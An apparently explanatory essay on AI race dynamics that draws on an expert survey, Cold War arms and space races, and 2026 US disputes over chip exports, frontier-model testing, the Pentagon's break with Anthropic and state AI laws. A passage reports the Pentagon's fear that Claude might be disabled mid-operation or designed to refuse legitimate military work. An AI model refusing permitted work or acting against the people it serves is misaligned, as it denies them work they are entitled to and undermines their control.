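One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or "state-like actors" race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. To estimate the harm over the next five years, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table compares competitive dynamics with three other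 risks the experts rated among the most severe.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

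The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 16.6 per cent figure runs from 12.0 to 21.6. It measures uncertainty about the experts' average opinion and does not measure whether that opinion is right.

With precautions, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three risks. According to the study, risks with high estimates have more room to fall, but competitive dynamics had the lowest starting estimate of the four. Experts may therefore think that race pressure responds unusually well to policy. The survey did not specify the precautions, so some experts may have imagined a domestic law and others an agreement between the United States and China.

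The definition also combines companies and states, so the study can't show which race worries experts more. Experts were asked how bad the results of racing would be, under a definition that already includes the idea that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so their answers are weak evidence that racing has this effect.

"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and severe damage to things such as democracy. In the race models, by contrast, a disaster usually leaves every competitor with nothing.

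Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and those who study AI races may worry about them more than other experts do. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, although one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

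The experiment, the games and the survey come from overlapping groups of researchers. Alexander Saeri led the Delphi study and co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising. The Anh Han co-wrote the paper on the race experiment and is one of the Delphi study's many authors, a large number of whom also answered its questions. Agreement among these sources is therefore less persuasive than it would be if the researchers had worked separately.

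### What opinion polls could add

The Delphi study is a poor guide to opinion in China, since 79 per cent of its participants came from Europe or North America. Polls of the public and of AI researchers in China and the United States could show how much support each government would have for a slower pace. Wording would matter a great deal. An American who wants companies to slow down for safety might answer differently if the question added that Chinese companies would carry on, and a Chinese respondent might do the same if told that American companies would. Pollsters could give each version to a random half of the sample and compare the answers to measure how much mentioning a rival weakens support for caution.

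Even a well-designed poll would record only what people say. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a national goal, and researchers anywhere may support caution in a survey while working to a tight release date. Public concern also doesn't reliably become policy, because a poll counts everyone's answer equally but a few officials or executives may decide whether to delay a model.

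## Past arms races and the divisions inside the states that ran them

Governments have opened many of their files on the arms races of the last century, so historians can often tell which officials advanced a programme, which tried to slow it, and what they said to each other about the rival state.

### Three explanations of one decision

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), explains this decision in three ways.

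The usual explanation of the US blockade in the Cuban missile crisis treats the United States as one rational actor that compares its options and picks the best. Kennedy's advisers considered six, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. A blockade was firmer than a diplomatic protest and less likely than an air strike to start a war. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in waters where the US Navy was far stronger than the Soviet navy.

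Allison's second explanation is organisational routine. A government consists of large organisations, and each mostly does what it has practised. Routine affected when Kennedy learned of the missiles. An agent in Cuba saw the back of one on 12 September, but reports like his usually took nine to 12 days to reach Washington. His arrived on 21 September, two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 4 October a committee approved a flight over the western end of the island. The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then argued about whose pilots would fly it, and the plane did not photograph the missiles until 14 October.

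Air Force routine also affected Kennedy's options. He at first wanted a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had plans for attacking Cuba and offered him a much larger operation of about 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft). It had classified the missiles as mobile, so its commanders would not promise that a small strike would destroy them all. A week later, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days.

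Allison's third explanation is bargaining among officials. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued against an air strike, as did Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who compared it to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The military chiefs, the head of the CIA and the secretary of state supported the strike. The president had more confidence in the three men who favoured a blockade, and on this account that is partly why he chose it.

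Allison sums up much of this explanation in the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job is a good predictor of what he will recommend.

#### The president's power to overrule

Stephen Krasner objects in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that the president chooses most of the people who bargain, decides which of them to listen to, and can dismiss them. On 27 October 1962, after a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy's committee of advisers decided to bomb a missile site, and he overruled it. The advisers' views also did not follow from their jobs. McNamara ran the armed forces but argued for restraint, and Robert Kennedy's job gave him no claim to take part in the decision.

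Krasner also thinks Allison's evidence is selective. The quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force accounts for only five of the ten days before the flight, and engine failure and bad weather account for the rest. Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade, including that he could still order an air strike if it failed. Krasner is most puzzled by why Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles that he knew did not greatly change the military balance, and he looks to Kennedy's values rather than his officials for an explanation. He also warns that if voters come to believe that a bureaucratic machine makes policy, they cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

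Allison reasonably replies that the missile crisis should suit the single-actor explanation better than almost any other event, because a few people made the decision under an extreme threat and the president gave it nearly all his time. If routines mattered even then, they should matter more in the many decisions that a president hardly sees. Krasner partly agrees, accepting that agencies can make policy when the president is not paying attention, and that in a crisis a president may have to choose from the options already available.

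Krasner finds Allison more convincing on how the government carried out the blockade than on why it chose one. Kennedy told the Navy to move its line of ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Allison infers from where sailors boarded a freighter that the Navy left the line where it was. The evidence for this is thin, and the two men disagree about the distances. Krasner has the line moving in from 800 miles to 500, while Allison describes 500 as the Navy's original plan.

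Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find Allison's second and third explanations hard to tell apart because both involve organisations with conflicting aims. They consider his version of the single-actor explanation too simple because it leaves out a government's uncertainty about what its rivals can do and want. In 1999, Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of Allison's book on the crisis, but Bernstein writes in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

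Bendor and Hammond's point about uncertainty is that even a united government can badly misjudge its rival, so a mistake in an arms race is not a sign of internal division. A stronger sign of division is that officials look at the same facts and reach the conclusions that suit their own organisations.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence agencies shared most of their evidence, which was thin, but their joint estimate of August 1960, since declassified, gave three different forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would have by the middle of 1961.

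| Who made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| **Air Force, August 1960** | 200 |
| **Director of the CIA, August 1960** | 150 |
| **Army and Navy, August 1960** | 50 |
| **Joint estimate, September 1961** | 10 to 25 |
| **Figure that historians usually give** | about 4 |

Some officers' estimates were much higher. Daniel Ellsberg, then an adviser to the Pentagon, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that in August 1961 the general in charge of the American bomber force believed the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles.

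The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had the most to gain from a high figure, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. Allison describes the same pattern in an earlier quarrel over the B-36 bomber. An admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, praised it. Symington later entered the Senate, where he was among the loudest in warning of a missile gap.

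Even the Army and Navy forecast was about 12 times too high, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the overestimates. American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would build missiles as fast as they could, and Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet model, the R-7, took many hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site, so Soviet leaders built a handful and waited for a better one. Allison suggests that bargaining over resources among those leaders may also have helped keep the number small.

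In September 1961, satellite photographs settled most of the argument over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, though the Air Force dissented from the new joint estimate and put the number at about 50. The American build-up continued. According to the journalist David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), Kennedy's staff thought 450 new missiles would be enough. McNamara agreed but asked for 950 because he thought Congress would attack any smaller request. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave Americans a reason to build missiles, but pressure from the Air Force and Congress helps explain why they built so many.

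The race's effect on safety is less clear on the American side than on the Soviet side. The US Air Force built its Atlas missiles and their bases while engineers were still testing the design, and in 1963 and 1964 four Atlas silos blew up during fuelling exercises. The fuel was dangerous in any case, so haste may only partly explain the explosions.

In October 1960, Soviet engineers preparing the first launch of the R-16 missile, a successor to the R-7, found a fault and repaired it on the launch pad without draining the fuel. An engine fired, and the explosion killed at least 74 people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had come to hurry the work along. Asif Siddiqi describes the accident in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history of the Soviet space programme published by NASA. The Soviet Union knew it was behind in usable missiles. But the engineers were also trying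 to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, and their chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, was competing for missile orders with another Soviet designer, Sergei Korolev.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the team's scientific work, describes the discovery in *Alsos* (1947).

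The Manhattan Project sped up after the danger of a German bomb had passed, which suggests that fear of Germany was not the only thing driving it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder than in the months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because the German danger had gone, and hardly anyone followed him.

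Officials had found other reasons to continue. The country was still fighting Japan, and a new weapon might end the war. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. In 1985, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge.

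The money already spent was another reason to finish the bomb. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that Congress would investigate it relentlessly if it failed. The officials responsible for the spending would have wanted a result even if the country had needed the bomb less. The single-actor explanation works here too, because a country that wanted to defeat Japan had reason enough to finish the bomb.

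The clearest case of haste affecting safety was the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945. President Harry Truman was about to meet Joseph Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted a result in time for the talks. He kept to the date although his weather forecaster expected thunderstorms, and on the night he delayed the test only until the rain had passed. The Army did not warn or evacuate the people living nearby. A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that radiation in some public areas reached about 10,000 times the rate current rules allow. Secrecy was as much to blame as the timetable. No other country was close to testing a bomb, so the pressure from abroad came from a meeting with an ally.

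Careless work also continued after the wartime rush had ended. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation after separate accidents with the same lump of plutonium. Daghlian's accident happened in August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's in May 1946, when a screwdriver he was using to hold two halves of a metal shell apart slipped. At the time, no rival of the United States was within three years of building a bomb.

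### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union was a real rival, but a slower one than most Americans thought, since its leaders did not approve their own landing programme until August 1964.

On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts died when a fire broke out in their Apollo 1 capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA's review board never identified the spark, but it described the conditions that made the fire so deadly. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. The crew needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch, and no rescue team was standing by because NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous. The board also criticised the capsule's design, workmanship and quality control.

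It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the race. The deadline encouraged people to hurry. But NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier capsules, because the equipment was lighter and simpler, and years of success had made the engineers less afraid of it.

American officials also disagreed about how much the race mattered. In a conversation he recorded in November 1962, President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that beating the Soviet Union to the Moon had to be the space programme's top priority. Webb wanted a broader programme of research. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together instead of racing, and Congress then forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent.

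An agency can evidently set itself a dangerous timetable even without a rival. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 killed seven people at a time when NASA was not racing anyone to a comparable goal. The presidential commission that investigated it found that NASA had put its staff under heavy pressure by trying to work up to 24 launches a year.

After the Apollo fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened quickly, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the Moon first, in July 1969. Its lead was apparently large enough for it to stay ahead despite the delay, though nobody at NASA could be sure of that at the time.

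#### The Soviet design bureaus

Soviet managers were more reckless. In April 1967 they launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft, and he died when its main parachute failed to open. Every uncrewed test of the spacecraft had gone badly. On the most recent, in February, the heat shield had burned through, and the capsule had come down on the frozen Aral Sea and sunk. Siddiqi describes strong political pressure to fly anyway. The Soviet Union had sent nobody into space for two years, in which time the Americans had flown 10 crews, and its leaders wanted a success for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. (A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the launch comes from a doubtful witness.)

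Soyuz 1 fits the idea that foreign rivalry makes people cut safety. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, is a better example of the harm caused by divisions within a country. Several design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, competed for the government's favour. Korolev's bureau was building the N1. He had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading maker of rocket engines, over which fuel to use, and Glushko refused to supply him. Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed 30. Meanwhile the government gave another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, a separate project to fly men around the Moon without landing.

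The N1's builders never fired the complete first stage on the ground, to save time and money. They launched the rocket four times between 1969 and 1972, and it failed every time. They skipped the test partly because the Americans were ahead, and partly because the bureaus had used up years and money fighting one another. An analyst who thought of the Soviet Union as one player with one budget would have expected a much stronger competitor.

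### Nuclear weapons accidents and the devices that prevent them

The arms race directly made some nuclear accidents more likely. The US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so from the late 1950s it kept some in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two of its bombs fell to earth. Parker Jones, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while working on *Command and Control* (2013).

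In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near an American base at Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. The United States then stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons, although its rivalry with the Soviet Union was just as serious as before. The United States gave up little by ending the flights, because by then it had many missiles in silos and submarines that a surprise attack could not easily destroy. The Defense Department counted 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

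Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines whether good management or good luck has prevented an accidental nuclear war. Some researchers who study organisations believe that backup systems, training and learning from mistakes can make even dangerous technology very safe. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, believe that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems that are complicated and leave little time to correct an error. Sagan searched military records and found more near misses than the official account suggested, which he took as support for Perrow.

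One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear, and set off an alarm that the Air Force had installed to protect its bases from sabotage. The alarm also sounded at other bases in the region. At one in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, and it gave the signal for war. Pilots were already moving fighters armed with nuclear weapons towards the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

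Sagan also found that organisations learned less from such events than they might have, because reporting a mistake could damage a career or a budget. This is Allison's organisational explanation applied to safety. The fighters carried nuclear weapons because of the Soviet threat, but the wiring and the reluctance to report mistakes were American problems.

#### Locks on the bomb

The United States also made its weapons much safer during the race. From 1958 to 1961, while it paused nuclear testing, scientists at Los Alamos ran very small experiments to check whether an accident could set off a bomb's nuclear charge. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited American bases in Europe and were alarmed by how lightly some of the weapons were guarded. Two years later Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons there.

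Commanders had mixed feelings about such devices. They wanted a weapon that would always work when the president ordered its use and would never go off otherwise, but a lock that helped prevent an unintended detonation could also make the weapon less likely to work when ordered. Schlosser describes how engineers at Sandia spent much of the 1970s and 1980s urging the Pentagon to put better safety devices into old weapons. The armed services often preferred to spend the money on new ones. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made that preference easier to defend, but the engineers disagreed with it even though they faced the same rivalry.

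American officials were willing to discuss this kind of safety with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, apparently hoping the Soviet government would adopt the idea. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell each other at once about any accident that might start a war.

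The basic race model cannot explain much of this, because it assumes that every precaution slows a competitor down. Putting a lock on a bomb hardly slowed production. It also gave the rival no advantage, and a Soviet bomb that could not go off by accident made Americans safer too. Safety measures of this kind can survive a bitter rivalry. The dangerous practices that lasted longest were those that officers thought they needed to win or survive a war, such as keeping bombers on airborne alert.

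### When two ministries fear different things

Officials in the same government can disagree a great deal about how bad a rival's success would be. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the American government argued about whether to build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against it. They thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would deter an attack even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. The military chiefs replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have one when the United States did not. Truman sided with the chiefs in January 1950.

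In the basic model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the laggard's enmity, so a quarrel like this one can matter more than the technology. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, and two ministries in the lagging country are competing to control its AI programme. The defence ministry's enmity is 1, and the science ministry's is 0.3.

If the defence ministry decides, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If the science ministry decides, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.67, and the risk falls to 33 per cent. An analyst who treated the country as one actor might average the two ministries' enmity to get 0.65. That gives a risk of 69 per cent, which is wrong whichever ministry is in charge.

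The numbers are invented, and in 1949 the country that was ahead had the divided government. Krasner's objection also applies, since an attentive leader can overrule both ministries. The example is most useful for decisions that leaders delegate, or when nobody outside the country can tell which officials the leader listens to.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Governments paid for all these programmes and ultimately controlled them. After the Apollo fire, NASA could halt every crewed American flight. Companies built the capsule and the rockets, but NASA was their only customer and could tell them to start over. American AI companies, by contrast, raise most of their own money, sell to millions of customers and decide when to release a model. A government that wanted a pause like NASA's would first have to find the legal power to impose one.

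Several AI companies compete inside each country, and the closest parallel to this may be the Soviet design bureaus, which duplicated one another's work and cited the American programme to justify their own projects. But the bureaus depended on a few officials for everything, while an AI company that loses a government's favour can often continue with private money.

Nobody could count Soviet missiles in 1960, so people could easily make estimates that suited them. Anyone can test a released AI model, so exaggerated claims about a rival's public models should not last as long as the belief in a missile gap did. Unreleased models and military systems are harder to check, and people with budgets or contracts at stake still have a reason to assume the worst about them.

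The launch-pad fire was also impossible to overlook, and it stopped the programme that caused it. Failures in AI systems may be harder to recognise, like the false alarm in Wisconsin, which would have gone unrecognised if Sagan had not found it in the records. If a developer conceals a failure for the same reasons Air Force officers did, its competitors cannot learn from it.

These four cases are also famous partly because something went wrong in them. Historians have written less about officials who took an extra year over a dangerous project with a rival close behind. No government ran the same programme both with and without a rival, so *Challenger* and the accidents at Los Alamos are about the closest comparisons available. They show that people can be careless without a foreign rival, but not how much safer the Apollo or Soyuz programmes would have been without one.

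## Who wants what in the United States: agencies, states and companies

Parts of today's arguments about AI in Washington became public within months, because a cabinet member complained on television, officials talked to reporters and an AI company took the Pentagon to court. Historians had to wait decades to read who argued for what in the nuclear and space programmes.

### Chips for Megaspeed

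Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys advanced Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, partly to Chinese firms. The Justice Department is investigating whether it broke US export controls, and Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. It has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

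On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. American firms need a licence to sell chips and certain other technology to companies on that list. The Commerce Department had not acted, and Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

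Under the export regulations, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds companies to the export control list by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list. When other agencies raised the case of Megaspeed, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls reportedly told them the decision was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* dates the pressure on Lutnick to autumn 2025.

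Commerce replied on 16 November in a joint statement with the Justice Department. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Justice then took the lead on a criminal investigation. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) gives the fullest account of the statement. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

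Accounts of Lutnick's reasons for holding back come mostly from anonymous officials, who told reporters that he feared a listing would worsen trade relations with China. He also reportedly thought it useful to keep China dependent on American AI technology. Commerce has not accepted that it delayed on purpose, but Trump said that Lutnick "might have delayed" to avoid "a blow-up with China". According to the Hindustan Times, Trump said that one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a blow-up, and that he understood both.

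An official's job is a poor guide to their position in this dispute. Allison's bargaining model suggests that the Commerce Department, which enforces chip controls, would want them strict, and that Bessent, who has led trade talks with Beijing, would want calm. Each took the opposite position. But Commerce also promotes American exports, so the model can explain either position after the fact.

Trump's description also exaggerates the split. In the week after Bessent's complaint, the administration blocked Chinese firms' remote access to the latest American chips. Bessent then said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10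 December.

The delay probably did little to speed up Chinese developers. Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off, so an earlier listing would mainly have stopped other American suppliers, and Megaspeed would have kept the chips it had. Commerce's licensing decisions involved far more chips. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two firms had asked for. Some of those sales may not have been completed, and Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping these chips to China.

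If China gets more chips, the American lead shrinks. In the basic race model, a smaller lead gives the leader less room for caution, unless friendlier relations also make the laggard less worried about losing. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore support either secretary's policy, although the secretaries reportedly argued about security and trade.

### Who tests frontier models

CAISI, the body that tests frontier models, also belongs to Commerce. It has skilled testers and has worked with the leading developers since the Biden administration, but it cannot force a company to submit a model or hold back a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

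In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since.

Meanwhile, officials were arguing about how much to test AI models. Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to examine a model before its release, and officials considered making approval compulsory.

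David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, reportedly raised objections with the president in person. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May. He said he did not want to do anything that could get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

The order he signed on 2 June makes the process voluntary and cuts the review to at most 30 days. It also rules out using the process as a compulsory licence, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify.

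Keeping the threshold secret stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the public will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

CAISI lost influence to the security officials. In June Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. It did publish its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied to protect CAISI.

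By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into White House offices. A White House official said the move was due to coordination problems with Commerce. But a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser six months earlier to help run the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear political appointees will soften the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

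This does not necessarily mean less testing. Security agencies may be more willing than CAISI to call a model dangerous, and companies may find them harder to ignore. But the public clearly knows less about the results, which makes it harder for competitors and outside researchers to learn from one another's failures.

The administration told companies in early June that it would not make them wait, but by the end of the month it had used export controls to hold up an American developer without a licensing law. On 1 July, within a month of the order, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Commerce would let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to their users. A week earlier, parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed restrictions, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after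 White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the armed services may use a model once they have it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputes.

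Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but would not give a supplier a veto over the military. Hegseth had a reasonable point about who should decide how a democracy fights, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company.

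In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth also told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. This is close to a written instruction to trade safety for speed. But the strategy is about military use, and it contains no instruction for companies to spend less on safety when they build a model.

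On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would contradict the first threat by treating the company as essential to national security.

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Neither announcement mentioned China. Yet on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the label, told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

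#### Two courts, two answers

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the administration had punished the company for criticising it, and that the Pentagon had ignored the limits of the law it relied on. The government made its whole written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it.

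In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk label for Anthropic under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered legitimate. The judges held that the company's good intentions made no difference under that law, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

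The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the rest of the government may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. The administration asked the court on 18 November to refuse.

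It is hard to say whether the dispute has sped up military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely and ended up without it, but OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the military did not go without a frontier model for long. The lasting effect may be on other suppliers, who have seen what happened to a competitor over two restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials argued that the label would discourage safeguards and hurt the United States in its competition with China.

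### State laws and attempts to override them

While federal agencies argued about a voluntary process, some states passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

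Under the law, each company writes its own plan, and a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. The law therefore doesn't set a safety floor in the sense of the race models. It mostly makes it riskier for companies to skip precautions they have promised in public. It imposes no waiting period, so it should hardly slow anyone down.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The New York law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's,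 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since adopted its own frontier-AI law.

The states have not raced to loosen their rules, but they haven't copied the strictest version either. New York first proposed much stricter rules than California's, then moved most of the way toward them. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

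States have little reason to undercut each other on these laws. A company cannot escape New York's rules by moving to Texas if it still wants customers in New York. It also sells much the same model everywhere, so it may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. The political scientist David Vogel called a similar pattern in environmental rules the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). States do undercut each other to attract data centres, which can be built almost anywhere. More than 30 states offer tax breaks for them, and this competition helps speed up the AI race.

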